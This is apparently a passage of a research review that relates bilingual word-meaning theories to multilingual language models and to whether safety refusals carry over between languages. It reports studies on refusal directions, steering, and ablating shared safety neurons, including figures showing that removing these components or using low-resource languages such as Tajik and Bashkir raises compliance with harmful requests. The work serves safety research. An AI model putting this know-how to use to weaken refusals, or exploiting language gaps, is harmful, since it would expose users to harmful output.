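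Pavlenko gives the example of a priming study by de Groot and Nas, in which the English *bird* did not prime the Dutch *vogel*. One reading of the result was that the two words have separate concepts. But Pavlenko suggests that if the same participants had sorted pictures into birds and *vogels*, they would quite possibly have made the same two piles. Priming can also suggest a shared meaning where none exists, because some words that look alike but differ in meaning prime each other.

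Researchers also commonly discard words that have no clear translation, prefer words for concrete objects, and show one typical picture of each object. They can hardly find that two languages divide up the world differently when they have removed the cases where they do. Kroll and Tokowicz, who take the opposing view, concede that translating concrete nouns and naming pictures out of context may have favoured the assumption of shared meaning.

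Pavlenko considers a Russian–English bilingual who can quickly translate *cup* as *chashka* and *glass* as *stakan*. She calls a china cup with a handle a *cup* or a *chashka*, and a drinking glass a *glass* or a *stakan*. On some models, that would be enough to show that each pair shares one concept. But when she sorts a larger set of containers, she groups the paper and plastic ones with the cups in English and with the *stakany* in Russian, where shape matters more than material. The translations therefore share typical examples but differ in which other containers they cover.

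Some mismatches of this kind are large. Ameel and colleagues showed household objects to speakers of Dutch and French in Belgium. The Dutch *tas* and French *tasse*, both roughly "cup", covered almost the same objects. But French speakers split the 25 objects that Dutch speakers called *fles* ("bottle") almost equally between two words. Bilinguals' use of those French words partly followed the Dutch category. In another study, even advanced users of English as a second language did not fully match native speakers in naming household objects.

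Pavlenko proposes a Modified Hierarchical Model to account for these results. It keeps the idea that learners begin with links between words and later connect L2 words directly to concepts. But its store of concepts includes some categories that both languages share, some that belong to only one language, and some that partly overlap. She gives *privacy* as an example of an English category without a Russian equivalent. In this model, learning a second language involves attaching new words to old concepts, changing the boundaries of old categories, and building new ones.

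The model distinguishes two errors that can look alike. A Finnish speaker who said in English that someone "bit himself in the language" knew the difference between a tongue and a language but chose the wrong word, because the Finnish *kieli* means both. An English speaker who calls a paper cup a *chashka* in Russian has the wrong boundary for the Russian category, because she is using the English concept for both languages. Pavlenko calls this second error conceptual transfer.

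Her objection is strongest against inferences from priming and translation times, including de Groot's inference that words people translate quickly share more features. It applies only partly to the scans, because they don't rely on speed, and the finer differences found by the Gallant Lab look much like what she would expect. The objection also doesn't justify a return to the idea of two separate stores, since the typical cases in her own examples usually match and the problems arise with less typical ones.

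### What should happen to a rule about harm

None of these researchers was writing about safety training, so what follows is an inference from their work. Suppose that a model learns to refuse harmful requests in English and then receives one in Swahili. Whether it refuses should depend on how it connects the two languages and on what it has attached the refusal to. Weinreich's three arrangements, in their pure forms, give these predictions:

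| Arrangement | Refusal attached to the concept | Refusal attached to English words |
|---|---|---|
| Compound: both words lead to one concept | Carries over | Does not carry over |
| Coordinate: each word has its own concept | Does not carry over | Does not carry over |
| Subordinate: the Swahili word leads to the English word first | Carries over | Carries over |

The upper left cell shows the shared-meaning prediction. A refusal in Swahili isn't enough to confirm it, because a model that in effect translated each request into English would also refuse correctly, even if its rule concerned only English words (bottom row). A failure to refuse in Swahili is ambiguous too, because it could come from separate concepts or from a rule about wording.

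The Distributed Feature Model turns these yes-or-no predictions into matters of degree. If an English word activates ten features and its translation activates eight of them, a refusal that depends on all ten should weaken in the second language, and one that depends mainly on the two missing features may not happen at all.

Pavlenko's work suggests that refusals should carry over best between languages for typical cases of harm. A request for help with poisoning a neighbour is probably a typical case of planned harm in any language. Refusals should carry over less reliably for borderline requests, such as those involving remarks that might or might not count as harassment, if languages draw the category's boundary in different places.

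Conceptual transfer also raises the possibility that a model applies the English boundary to every language. It would then behave consistently but still be wrong by the standards of Swahili speakers. Safety tests translated from English would probably miss this because they start from what English speakers thought to ask, which is much the same bias that Pavlenko found in the bilingual experiments.

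Under BIA+, the prediction could fail even when the concept is fully shared, because recognising harm and responding to it are separate steps. The second step could fail for at least two reasons. The Swahili words might activate the idea of harm too weakly to trigger a refusal. Or the model might have learned to refuse only when a request is both harmful and in English. Dijkstra and van Heuven suggest that people asked to pick out English words use the language tag in a similar way. If all of the model's refusal examples are in English, they would not train it to ignore the language of the request.

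An experiment could distinguish these two explanations by stating the harm more plainly in Swahili. This should bring the refusals back if the signal is too weak, but shouldn't help much if refusal depends on the request being in English. Aziz and colleagues found that the internal signal of harm is present but weaker in low-resource languages, which fits the weak-signal explanation better, at least for the three models they examined.

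## Shared meanings inside multilingual language models

Psycholinguists cannot observe concepts directly in a bilingual's brain, so they have had to infer much from response times. Researchers can read every number that an open language model computes. A model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and each layer represents a word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Words that the model treats similarly tend to have similar vectors. If models have anything like a concept level, *dog* and its Russian equivalent *sobaka* should have similar vectors at some layer, although the words look nothing alike.

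### Concept, language and remainder

In *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, Mathewson (2026) looked for a shared concept level in NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. The study examined the encoder of a small version of the model, the half that processes the text to be translated. The test words came from the Swadesh list, a set of basic concepts such as *dog*, *night* and *water* that linguists use to compare languages. The study compared 13,635 vectors, one for each of 101 concepts in each of 135 languages.

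Mathewson treats each vector as a sum of four parts:

e(c, ℓ) = m + μ(c) + λ(ℓ) + ε(c, ℓ)

Here e(c, ℓ) is the vector for concept c in language ℓ, and m is the average of all the vectors. The concept part, μ(c), is what the words for one concept have in common. For *dog*, it is the average vector of the 135 words for "dog" minus m. The language shift, λ(ℓ), is what the words of one language have in common. For Russian, it is the average vector of the 101 Russian words minus m. The remainder, ε(c, ℓ), is the part of a particular word's vector, such as the one for *sobaka*, that these averages don't explain.

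The variance of the vectors, which measures how widely they spread around the overall average, divides exactly among the last three parts. Mathewson calculated each part's share for words on their own and for words placed in the English sentence "I saw a … near the river."

| | Word alone | Word in an English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 44.7% | 64.4% |
| Language shift | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Remainder | 29.6% | 31.8% |
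| Distance ratio, language shift included | 1.15 | 2.25 |
| Distance ratio, language shift removed | 2.46 | 2.69 |

Isolated words are the fairer test, because putting every word into the same English sentence makes their vectors more similar. Even for isolated words, the concept explains more of the vector than the language does.

The ratio in the last two rows is the average distance between different concepts divided by the average distance between words for the same concept in different languages. Each concept is represented by the average of its words. The ratio is high if *dog* is far from *night* and the words for "dog" are close together. Shuffling the concepts at random within each language gives a ratio of about 1.01.

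For isolated words, the ratio was 1.15, barely above chance, but it rose to 2.46 after Mathewson subtracted each language's shift. NLLB-200 seems to arrange meanings in roughly the same way for each language, but in a different position. Shared spelling can't explain the similarity, since the ratio reached 2.60 when Mathewson compared only languages with different scripts.

The fit is imperfect, and the deviations are partly systematic. If a language's word for "man" is shifted from its usual position, its word for "woman" tends to be shifted in a similar direction, while words for unrelated concepts shift independently. Mathewson compares this pattern with the finer differences between languages that the Gallant Lab found in bilinguals' brains.

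Mathewson did the subtraction, but it is unclear whether the model does anything equivalent. Suppose a model refuses whenever a weighted sum of the numbers in a request's vector passes some threshold. A language shift would then add the same amount to the sum for every request in that language. If this amount is close to zero, a refusal learned in English should carry over. If it is strongly negative, plainly harmful requests could fall below the threshold, even though the model still separates them from harmless ones. This is an inference that stretches Mathewson's equation from single words to whole requests, but it shows how a model could share concepts between languages and still refuse less in some of them, much as Aziz and colleagues observed.

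NLLB-200 also offers some support for the exposure prediction. Words from 40 well-resourced national languages were closer on average to other languages' words (a distance of 0.24) than words from 95 lower-resource languages were (0.30). Mathewson likens this to the stronger links of L1 words in the Revised Hierarchical Model. But NLLB-200 also breaks words from some low-resource languages into more pieces, which could blur their vectors for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

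A bigger reason for caution about applying these results to chatbots is that NLLB-200 learned from pairs of translated sentences, so its training directly rewarded it for treating translations alike. Chatbots learn mainly from ordinary text, most of it in one language at a time.

### Shared grammar and shared machinery

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied the general-purpose models Llama 3 8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya 23 8B, built for 23 languages. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's vectors into many features. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, such as plural nouns, and only a few are active at a time.

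For each language and each grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from activity in the model's middle layer. They found the 32 features with the most influence on each classifier. Up to half of these were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

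To check that the shared features mattered, the researchers switched them off. For Llama 3, removing every feature shared by at least two languages reduced the classifiers' average accuracy to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%, so a small set of very multilingual features accounted for most of the drop. The researchers also set a single feature to a high value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the grammar of the translation as intended, for example from singular to plural. But it didn't work for every concept, and they often had to set the feature well beyond its natural range.

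The overlap was about as large in Llama as in Aya, which suggests that a model can develop shared concepts even when its training data isn't balanced across languages. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that these shared concepts help explain why training a model to avoid toxic text in one language also works in others.

Still, the concept of a plural noun is very different from that of harmful intent. Brinkmann and colleagues also found that some features with a strong influence on a classifier had little effect on what the model wrote. A model can apparently represent a concept without using it to produce text, which weakens any argument that infers shared refusals directly from shared concepts.

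Potter and colleagues asked whether bilinguals translate through direct links between words or through concepts. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, asked nearly the same question about models. If a model had learned a special link between two languages, such as Turkish and Hebrew, it should translate that pair better than expected from its general ability in each. Brinton and colleagues found little sign of this. One number for each source language and one for each target language accounted for 93% of the variation in Llama 3.1 8B's translation scores, and 88% in Aya 23 8B's.

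They also trained models further on Xhosa, a language of South Africa. One version of Llama received pairs of Xhosa and English sentences, and another received text that was 80% Xhosa, with no translations. They scored the models' translations from Xhosa into English using BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. Llama's score rose from 16.8 to 24.9 with the sentence pairs and to 24.8 without them. A smaller Aya model's score rose from 23.5 to 27.8 with translations and to 26.6 without them. It seems that the models mostly needed to get better at Xhosa, and could otherwise translate using abilities they already had.

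The parts of a model that translate also seem to be shared. Brinton and colleagues disabled the ten components that contributed most to correct translations into each language. This worsened both the models' translations and their answers to multiple-choice questions asked in a single language. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026), researchers extracted a pattern of activity from a model translating English words into one language. Adding that pattern to the model's activity helped it translate correctly into several other languages.

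If refusal draws on the same shared meanings, then training on ordinary Swahili text might improve refusals in Swahili without any Swahili safety examples. But Brinton and colleagues measured translation, so extending their results to safety is an inference. Their results also fit another explanation, that the model turns everything into English first. How well it translated Turkish into Hebrew would then depend on how well it translated Turkish into English and English into Hebrew, and again it would need no special link between Turkish and Hebrew.

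### Does the route run through English?

In Weinreich's terms, a model that translated every request into English would have a subordinate arrangement. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) ask whether a model works in a representation space centred on its main training language, in one that belongs to no language, or in a different one for each language it receives. They conclude that current models work in a space centred on English.

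Their main tool was the logit lens, which takes a vector from a middle layer and finds the word the model would produce if it stopped there. While Llama 3.1 70B was writing a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed *water*, *lake* and *sun* before the French words appeared. Small grammatical words such as *du* and *le* didn't appear in English first. When the models wrote in Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared first for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which had the most multilingual training of the four.

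A weakness of the logit lens is that it can only output words. If a model had a language-neutral concept of water that lay a little closer to the English word than to any other, the lens would still show *water*. In steering experiments, Schut and colleagues added vectors to a model's activity to push its writing towards a topic, such as animals. When the model was writing in French, German, Dutch or Mandarin, vectors derived from English text generally worked better than vectors derived from the language it was writing in. This result is harder to reconcile with a language-neutral space, where the source language shouldn't matter much.

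But vectors for the same topic were fairly similar across languages. Schut and colleagues also blended a model's internal states for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and in Dutch. Changing the blend changed the language of the answer but generally left its accuracy about the same. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes similar evidence from experiments in which researchers copied activity from one prompt into another and changed the concept and the language independently.

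The sharp choice between "English" and "neutral" may therefore be misleading. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that the common medium consists of concepts, probably biased towards how English handles them. Researchers disagree even about individual models. Anthropic reports that Claude has features shared across English, French and Chinese, and calls this a degree of conceptual universality. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites Anthropic's work as evidence that models often default to English internally, while *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites it as evidence of concepts that belong to no language.

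English has no special status in itself. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* notes that two models trained mainly on Japanese, Swallow and LLM-jp, default to Japanese. In *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), researchers gave two older models factual questions in Chinese and identified the languages of the words the logit lens produced. English dominated the middle and upper layers of Llama 2, while BLOOM had a more varied mixture of languages. Each model's mixture changed little when the questions were in another language. These findings support treating a model's dominant training language as its L1.

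Some models also translate into English explicitly. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools, and gave them a translation tool. Translation made up 50.5% of Qwen 3's tool calls, compared with 18.0% of Sarvam's. Removing the translation into English made the agents behave less consistently between languages, and the effect was larger for models that relied on it more. Telling the models to reason in the user's language hardly helped, because they complied less than 1% of the time.

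If a model internally translates other languages into English, as in the subordinate arrangement, even a refusal tied to English wording could protect users of those languages. But that protection would depend on the quality of the internal translation, which nobody sees.

### When a second language changes the first

The research on household objects showed that the Dutch category of bottles sometimes influences how people who speak both Dutch and French use French words. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether something similar happens in models. They trained 40 matched models of 310 million parameters each, because existing models differ too much in size, data and other ways for a comparison to answer the question. They trained some only on English and others on alternating blocks of English and one other language: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian,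 Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

Separately trained models encode words differently, so their vectors can't be compared directly. Mukherjee and colleagues first rotated one model's vectors to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then measured where 1,000 other English concepts, including ones about family, religion, food and law, fell between the two words in each of 50 pairs of opposites, such as *individual* and *collective*. For example, a model's vector for a wedding dress might lie nearer to *white* or to *red*.

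The bilingual models placed these English concepts differently from the English-only models. Two English-only models also differ somewhat if they start from different random numbers, so Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted that difference. The bilingual models still differed in all 32 comparisons. The differences were largest in the middle layers, where a model combines words with their context, while the vectors that the models first assign to words hardly differed. The same English concept could move towards opposite ends of a scale depending on which language the model had learned alongside English.

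A bilingual model must either train for longer than an English-only model or train on less English, so Mukherjee and colleagues ran the comparison both ways. With equal amounts of English, the typical difference was 0.16 when the models shared English documents and 0.18 when they didn't. With equal total training, the differences were 0.53 and 0.32 respectively, but the English-only models had then trained on twice as much English, which may explain part of the increase. Because the effect appeared in both versions, it is hard to attribute to either imbalance alone. The experiment doesn't rule out that extra training on something else, such as computer code, might also shift English concepts.

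These numbers don't translate simply into behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues measured only internal activity, in very small models, and trained one model per second language in each condition. If the effect holds in large models, other languages alter the shared concept level rather than simply attaching to English. Adding languages could then slightly change the concepts that an English safety rule depends on, so developers would have reason to repeat their English tests whenever they change the mixture of languages. This recommendation is an extrapolation from the study.

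### Models and bilinguals on the same tests

A model with a shared concept level may not handle words as bilinguals do. Testing both on the same materials allows a closer comparison. Some studies use structural priming, the tendency to reuse a recently encountered sentence structure. In *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models on two languages, varying the amount of each and the order of training. Priming was more robust when the languages were more similar.

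Words that look the same in two languages provide a sharper test. *Winter* is a cognate in Dutch and English because it has the same form and meaning in both. *Brand* is a false friend because it means "fire" in Dutch. Bilinguals usually read cognates faster than comparable words that exist in only one language. They read false friends more slowly than those single-language words, or at about the same speed. The usual explanation is that both meanings of a false friend become active and compete.

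Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, trained small models to resemble a Dutch speaker who had learned English later. Three quarters of the training text was Dutch, and the Dutch came first in each round of training. The four versions differed in how they stored words spelled the same in both languages, which could have one shared vocabulary entry or a separate entry for each language. They then gave the models sentences from two experiments with Dutch–English bilinguals and measured surprisal, a common stand-in for reading time that is higher the less a model expects a word.

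| Words with one entry for both languages | Cognates | False friends |
|---|---|---|
| All words with the same spelling | Easier | Easier |
| Cognates only | Easier | No difference |
| False friends only | No difference | Easier |
| Neither | No difference | No difference |
| Bilingual readers in the two experiments | Easier | No difference |

Only the version that shared entries for cognates but not false friends matched the human readers. Researchers usually build bilingual models like the version in the first row, where false friends are easier than ordinary words. Škrjanec and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to frequency. *Brand* appears in both Dutch and English text, so a shared entry for it gets more training, and the conflicting meanings do little to offset that benefit.

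Škrjanec and colleagues acknowledge that the match in the second row doesn't explain very well how bilinguals process cognates. They had to tell the model in advance which words were cognates, whereas a bilingual's brain gets no such labels. The comparison for false friends is also weak, because it rests on one experiment, with 32 sentence pairs, in which human readers showed no effect either way.

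*Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty, 2025) tested ready-made models by asking whether an English word and a word in Spanish, French or German meant the same thing. Llama 3 was right for 95% of cognates, 72% of translation equivalents that look different, and 25% of false friends. Guessing would have scored 50%. Mistral and Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern. When a false friend had exactly the same spelling in both languages, like the German *Gift* ("poison"), Llama 3 was almost always wrong. BLOOMZ was right for 90% of false friends, but it answered that nearly every pair differed in meaning.

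The models had evidently relied on spelling. In a second task, they had to choose the correct meaning of a word from two options, and the five models averaged between 48% and 65%. Cognates were no easier for them than other words, whereas bilinguals retrieve a word more easily when it shares its form and meaning across their languages. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would do much better, but the results show that a model can match words well with little access to their meanings.

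Tanwar and colleagues also placed words from one language in sentences written in another. In "The *balón* floated gently into the sky", the Spanish word for a ball appears where the sentence calls for a balloon. Llama 3.1 arrived at the meaning that fitted the sentence for about 70% of the Spanish, French and German words placed in English sentences. It did so for only 34% of the English words placed in sentences in those languages, usually keeping the English meaning. This imbalance looks a little like the effect of a dominant first language. It fits less well with BIA+, in which a word's language has little influence on how a reader recognizes the word.

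A model's reliance on spelling probably matters less for harmful requests than these tests suggest. Someone who asks about *Gift* in German will normally use enough other German words to make clear that it means "poison". The risk may be greater for very short requests and for messages that mix languages.

### Where the comparison could break

Many of the bilinguals in these experiments learned their L2 after their L1, so they began by attaching new words to concepts they already had. Most models are trained on a mixture of languages, which makes them more like children who grow up with two languages, except that one language may make up more than nine tenths of a model's training data. The order of training seems to matter. Škrjanec and colleagues report earlier work in which models showed the human advantage for cognates only under certain arrangements, such as training on the L1 before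 a mixture of the two languages. Predictions based on late learners, including those about links that run from an L2 word through its L1 translation, may therefore fit ordinary models badly.

A model trained only on text has also never seen a dog or burned a hand. For a person, such experience ties *dog* and *sobaka* to the same thing in the world, while a text-only model has to infer the connection from which words appear together. Text carries a surprising amount of this information. Mathewson found a pattern in NLLB-200, a text-only model, that separates warm colours such as red and orange from cool ones such as blue and green. The lack of experience may matter more for harm, because people learn what an injury or a threat is partly by feeling pain and fear. Many newer models also train on images, which narrows the difference without removing it.

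Differences in scale make it harder to generalize from small models to large ones, and from people to models. The models built for controlled comparisons are tiny. Those of Škrjanec and colleagues learned from about 400 million tokens and two languages, whereas commercial models learn from many times more of both. Researchers can vary one thing at a time in small models, but a large model might develop shared concepts that a small one can't. A large model also processes far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so even a tiny share of its training data may contain a great deal of text in a given language. A low-resource language for a model can therefore be quite different from a language that a person has barely learned.

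The difference most relevant to refusals is that models get safety training last, while children learn what they must not do as they learn to speak, often in the same conversations. An adult bilingual who learns a new workplace rule in one language is therefore a closer match to a model than a child learning right from wrong. But most research on the bilingual lexicon concerns links between words and meanings built up over years of use, not rules added afterwards. The models that Mathewson and Mukherjee and colleagues examined had no safety training, so the findings show shared concepts that refusals could be linked to, but not whether safety training creates those links.

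## Whether refusal is tied to shared meanings

To test whether refusal depends on concepts shared between languages, researchers have looked for the internal activity that accompanies refusal in one language and checked whether it also affects refusal in others.

### The refusal direction

The usual method compares a model's activity on harmful and harmless requests. At a chosen layer, and at a chosen token near the end of the prompt, each request t produces one vector, x(t). The refusal direction, r, is the average vector for the harmful requests minus the average for the harmless ones:

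r = v(harmful) − v(harmless), where v(D) = (1/|D|) Σ x(t)

The sum is over all the requests in a set D, and |D| is the number of requests in D. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to each request and leaves what the harmful ones have in common. A request's score is how far its vector extends along this direction. Strengthening a model's activity along the direction makes the model refuse more, and weakening that activity makes it refuse less, so the direction has a causal role in refusal.

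But the subtraction captures both the harmfulness of a request and the model's inclination to refuse it, because the model is usually about to refuse the harmful requests. Wang and colleagues left out harmful requests that the model wasn't inclined to refuse, while Aziz and colleagues call nearly the same quantity a harmfulness direction. The direction may also partly reflect topic, because Wang and colleagues took their harmless requests from a general collection of instructions unrelated to the harmful ones.

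### One direction for many languages

Wang and colleagues calculated refusal directions separately for different languages, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests in each. If refusal depended on the words of each language, these directions should have had little in common.

The refusal directions from different languages were nearly parallel. In all three models tested, a direction from German, Chinese or Thai affected refusals about as strongly as the English direction did, across the languages in which the models refused reliably. Differences in script and language family hardly mattered. The directions were most alike around the middle layers, where other studies have found concepts shared between languages.

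The parallel refusal directions across languages are probably the best evidence for the shared-meaning prediction. German and Thai requests for the same thing look nothing alike, so separate rules about wording would probably not produce the same direction in both. However, a model that internally translated every request into English would also have parallel directions.

Wang and colleagues then asked how clearly the models kept harmful and harmless requests apart. They used the silhouette score, which compares a request's average distance from requests of its own kind (a) with its average distance from the other kind (b):

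s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the two groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The table gives the average scores.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| German | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Thai | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

English had the clearest separation in every model. Harmful requests that the models answered tended to lie between the harmful and harmless groups.

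The directions can be parallel across languages even when harmful and harmless requests are poorly separated in one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses any request that scores above 6. In English, harmful requests score about 10 and harmless ones about 2, so the model handles both correctly. In another language, harmful requests score about 5 and harmless ones about 4. The difference is in the same direction, and raising the scores would still produce refusals. The two languages therefore share a refusal response, but harmful requests in the second language score too low to trigger it.

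Wang and colleagues explain the failures outside English in roughly this way, and one of their experiments fits the explanation well. They took harmful requests that the models had answered and shifted the models' internal activity on those requests towards their activity on requests they had refused. In the six languages reported, which didn't include Yoruba, the models then complied with at most 25% of these requests, and often with none.

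The paper's own separation scores fit this explanation less well. On Llama and Qwen, Yoruba requests were better separated than German ones, yet both models answered far more of the harmful requests in Yoruba. Only Gemma showed the expected pattern. Poor separation, at least as measured by the silhouette score, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### Languages with almost no protection

Yoruba was also an exception in that its direction transferred poorly to other languages, especially on Llama and Qwen, the two models with the weakest protection in Yoruba. To test whether this was specific to Yoruba, Ivanova repeated the experiments in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen 2.5 14B. The separation score fell from 0.356 in English to 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. In this model, the languages with the lowest separation scores also had the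 highest compliance.

Ivanova then added the English refusal direction to the model's activity while it handled harmful requests in the other languages. The share of requests the model complied with fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in Belarusian, from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik.

Adding a direction calculated entirely from English had a partial effect in Bashkir and Tajik, raising the model's refusals of harmful requests from about one in ten to more than half. The model could evidently refuse in these languages, even though harmful requests had rarely triggered a refusal. Adding more of the direction might have raised refusals further, since Aziz and colleagues found that low-resource languages needed a larger addition before refusals peaked. But Ivanova reports this test only for harmful requests, so some of the gain could come from a general increase in refusals that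 included harmless requests.

Testing directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik is harder. The test is to weaken the activity along a direction and see whether compliance rises. But the model already complied with 92% of harmful requests in Tajik, which leaves room for a rise of only eight points. To correct for this ceiling, Ivanova divides the change in compliance by the largest rise that was possible:

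Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

A Δ of 1 means that compliance rose as far as it could, and 0 means that it did not change. The English direction raised compliance in Tajik from 0.920 to 0.991, which is only seven points but gives a Δ of 0.89. The table applies the correction to all of Ivanova's compliance rates.

| Direction taken from | Effect in English | In Belarusian | In Bashkir | In Tajik |
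|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.26 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from about 25% to 72%, far more than chance could explain, so it must contain something relevant to refusal. Ivanova therefore goes a little too far in concluding that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably change refusals in any language, including their own.

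The large negative values of Δ also call for caution, because small changes in compliance produce very large values when a model already complies with nearly everything. For example, weakening the activity along the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir from 88% to 72%, and the correction divides that 16-point drop by the 12 points between 88% and 100%.

Still, the English direction affected refusals in Tajik much more than Tajik's own direction did. One likely reason is that the model refused so few Tajik requests. If it treats most harmful Tajik requests much like harmless ones, subtracting one average from the other leaves mainly noise. On this reading, the few refusals in Tajik rely on the same mechanism as refusals in English, rather than on a separate, weak one. This is an inference from the table, and Ivanova doesn't test it directly.

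The choice of layer may also explain some of the failure. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, but the two were more similar at later layers. The translations are another possible cause. Ivanova checked machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident in the check for Bashkir, the language with the worst separation.

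### Detecting harm and acting on it

Aziz and colleagues found that models often detect harm in low-resource languages without refusing. To measure how well the models detect harm, they calculated a single direction from ten well-resourced languages and checked how often a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher along it than a randomly chosen harmless one. The rate was above 0.85 for most of the 23 languages, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

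This need not conflict with the poor separation that Wang and colleagues found, because the two methods measure different things. The silhouette score uses distances across all the numbers in a vector, so it falls if requests are widely scattered for reasons unrelated to harm. Aziz and colleagues looked only at the order of requests along one direction. Their measure is also unaffected by the overall level of the scores, which was lower for harmful requests in low-resource languages.

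If low scores are the only problem, a new threshold should fix much of it. Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier to detect harmful requests from the model's activity in well-resourced languages, then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. They strengthened the model's activity along the shared direction when the classifier labelled a request harmful and removed that activity when it labelled one harmless. Across six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%.

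The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the requests involved. In Qwen, it had caught 68% of them, but the model answered anyway, even with the direction added. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two causes. The classifier is the researchers' own, so the model might not detect the same requests without it. Still, Qwen's failures show that the threshold wasn't the only problem.

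Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, separated the detection of harm from refusal. They studied Sarvam-30B, an Indian model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and tested it in English and five Indian languages. They paired each harmful request with a similar harmless one, so they were less likely to be measuring a difference in topic. They calculated one direction from harmful and harmless requests and another from responses in which the model refused or complied.

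The harm direction was nearly the same in every language. Its cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. But the refusal direction was almost perpendicular to the harm direction, with a similarity of no more than 0.10 at any layer. The harm signal appeared in the middle layers, while most of the change associated with refusing came near the final layer.

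Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model: most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely related to harm. They measured the overlap between two languages as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either list. Between English and the Indian languages, this overlap peaked at 0.43 in the middle of the network and fell to 0.03 in the last layer, about what chance would give. The model seems to use shared parts to detect harm but language-specific parts to produce refusals. This resembles the separation in BIA+ between identifying words and deciding how to respond.

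Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages isn't a failure to detect harm, but their results suggest that a weaker harm signal may be part of the explanation. The average difference between harmful and harmless requests was 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. When the researchers strengthened the harm signal at every step of the response, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases. A strong enough harm signal can therefore produce refusals in Indian languages.

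They also found a late component that works against refusal. When they halved its influence, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, with little loss of fluency. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had a similar late structure and the same loss of overlap between experts. It complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. But this version doesn't write out its reasoning, so the findings about how refusal develops during a response come only from Sarvam.

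### Shared safety neurons and pathways

A direction summarises the activity of a whole layer. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual neurons responsible for refusal. A neuron in a language model is a small group of parameters. They compared 802 harmful requests paired with refusals to 1,000 ordinary requests paired with normal answers, translated into several languages.

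The researchers measured how much removing each neuron changed the model's output. For each language, they kept the neurons that ranked in the top 3% of their layer on the harmful requests but not on the ordinary ones. The neurons kept for both English and another language were that language's shared safety neurons, and they made up less than 0.3% of the total.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, argue that a list of separate neurons misses how neurons act together. They also began with neurons that mattered more for harmful requests than for ordinary ones, though in a different part of the network. They then linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if both tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing the first changed the second. The resulting chains are safety pathways, and the links that English shares with another language are shared pathways.

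Both groups suppressed these components and counted how many harmful requests the models then answered. As a control, they suppressed an equal number of randomly chosen components. The table shows the change, in percentage points, on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages.

| Study and model | Random components | Shared with English | All safety components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B | +1.0 | +11.9 | +32.6 |
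| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | +1.4 | +5.7 | +36.0 |
| Miao and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B | +0.2 | +35.2 | +33.5 |
| Miao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | −2.8 | +9.8 | +17.2 |

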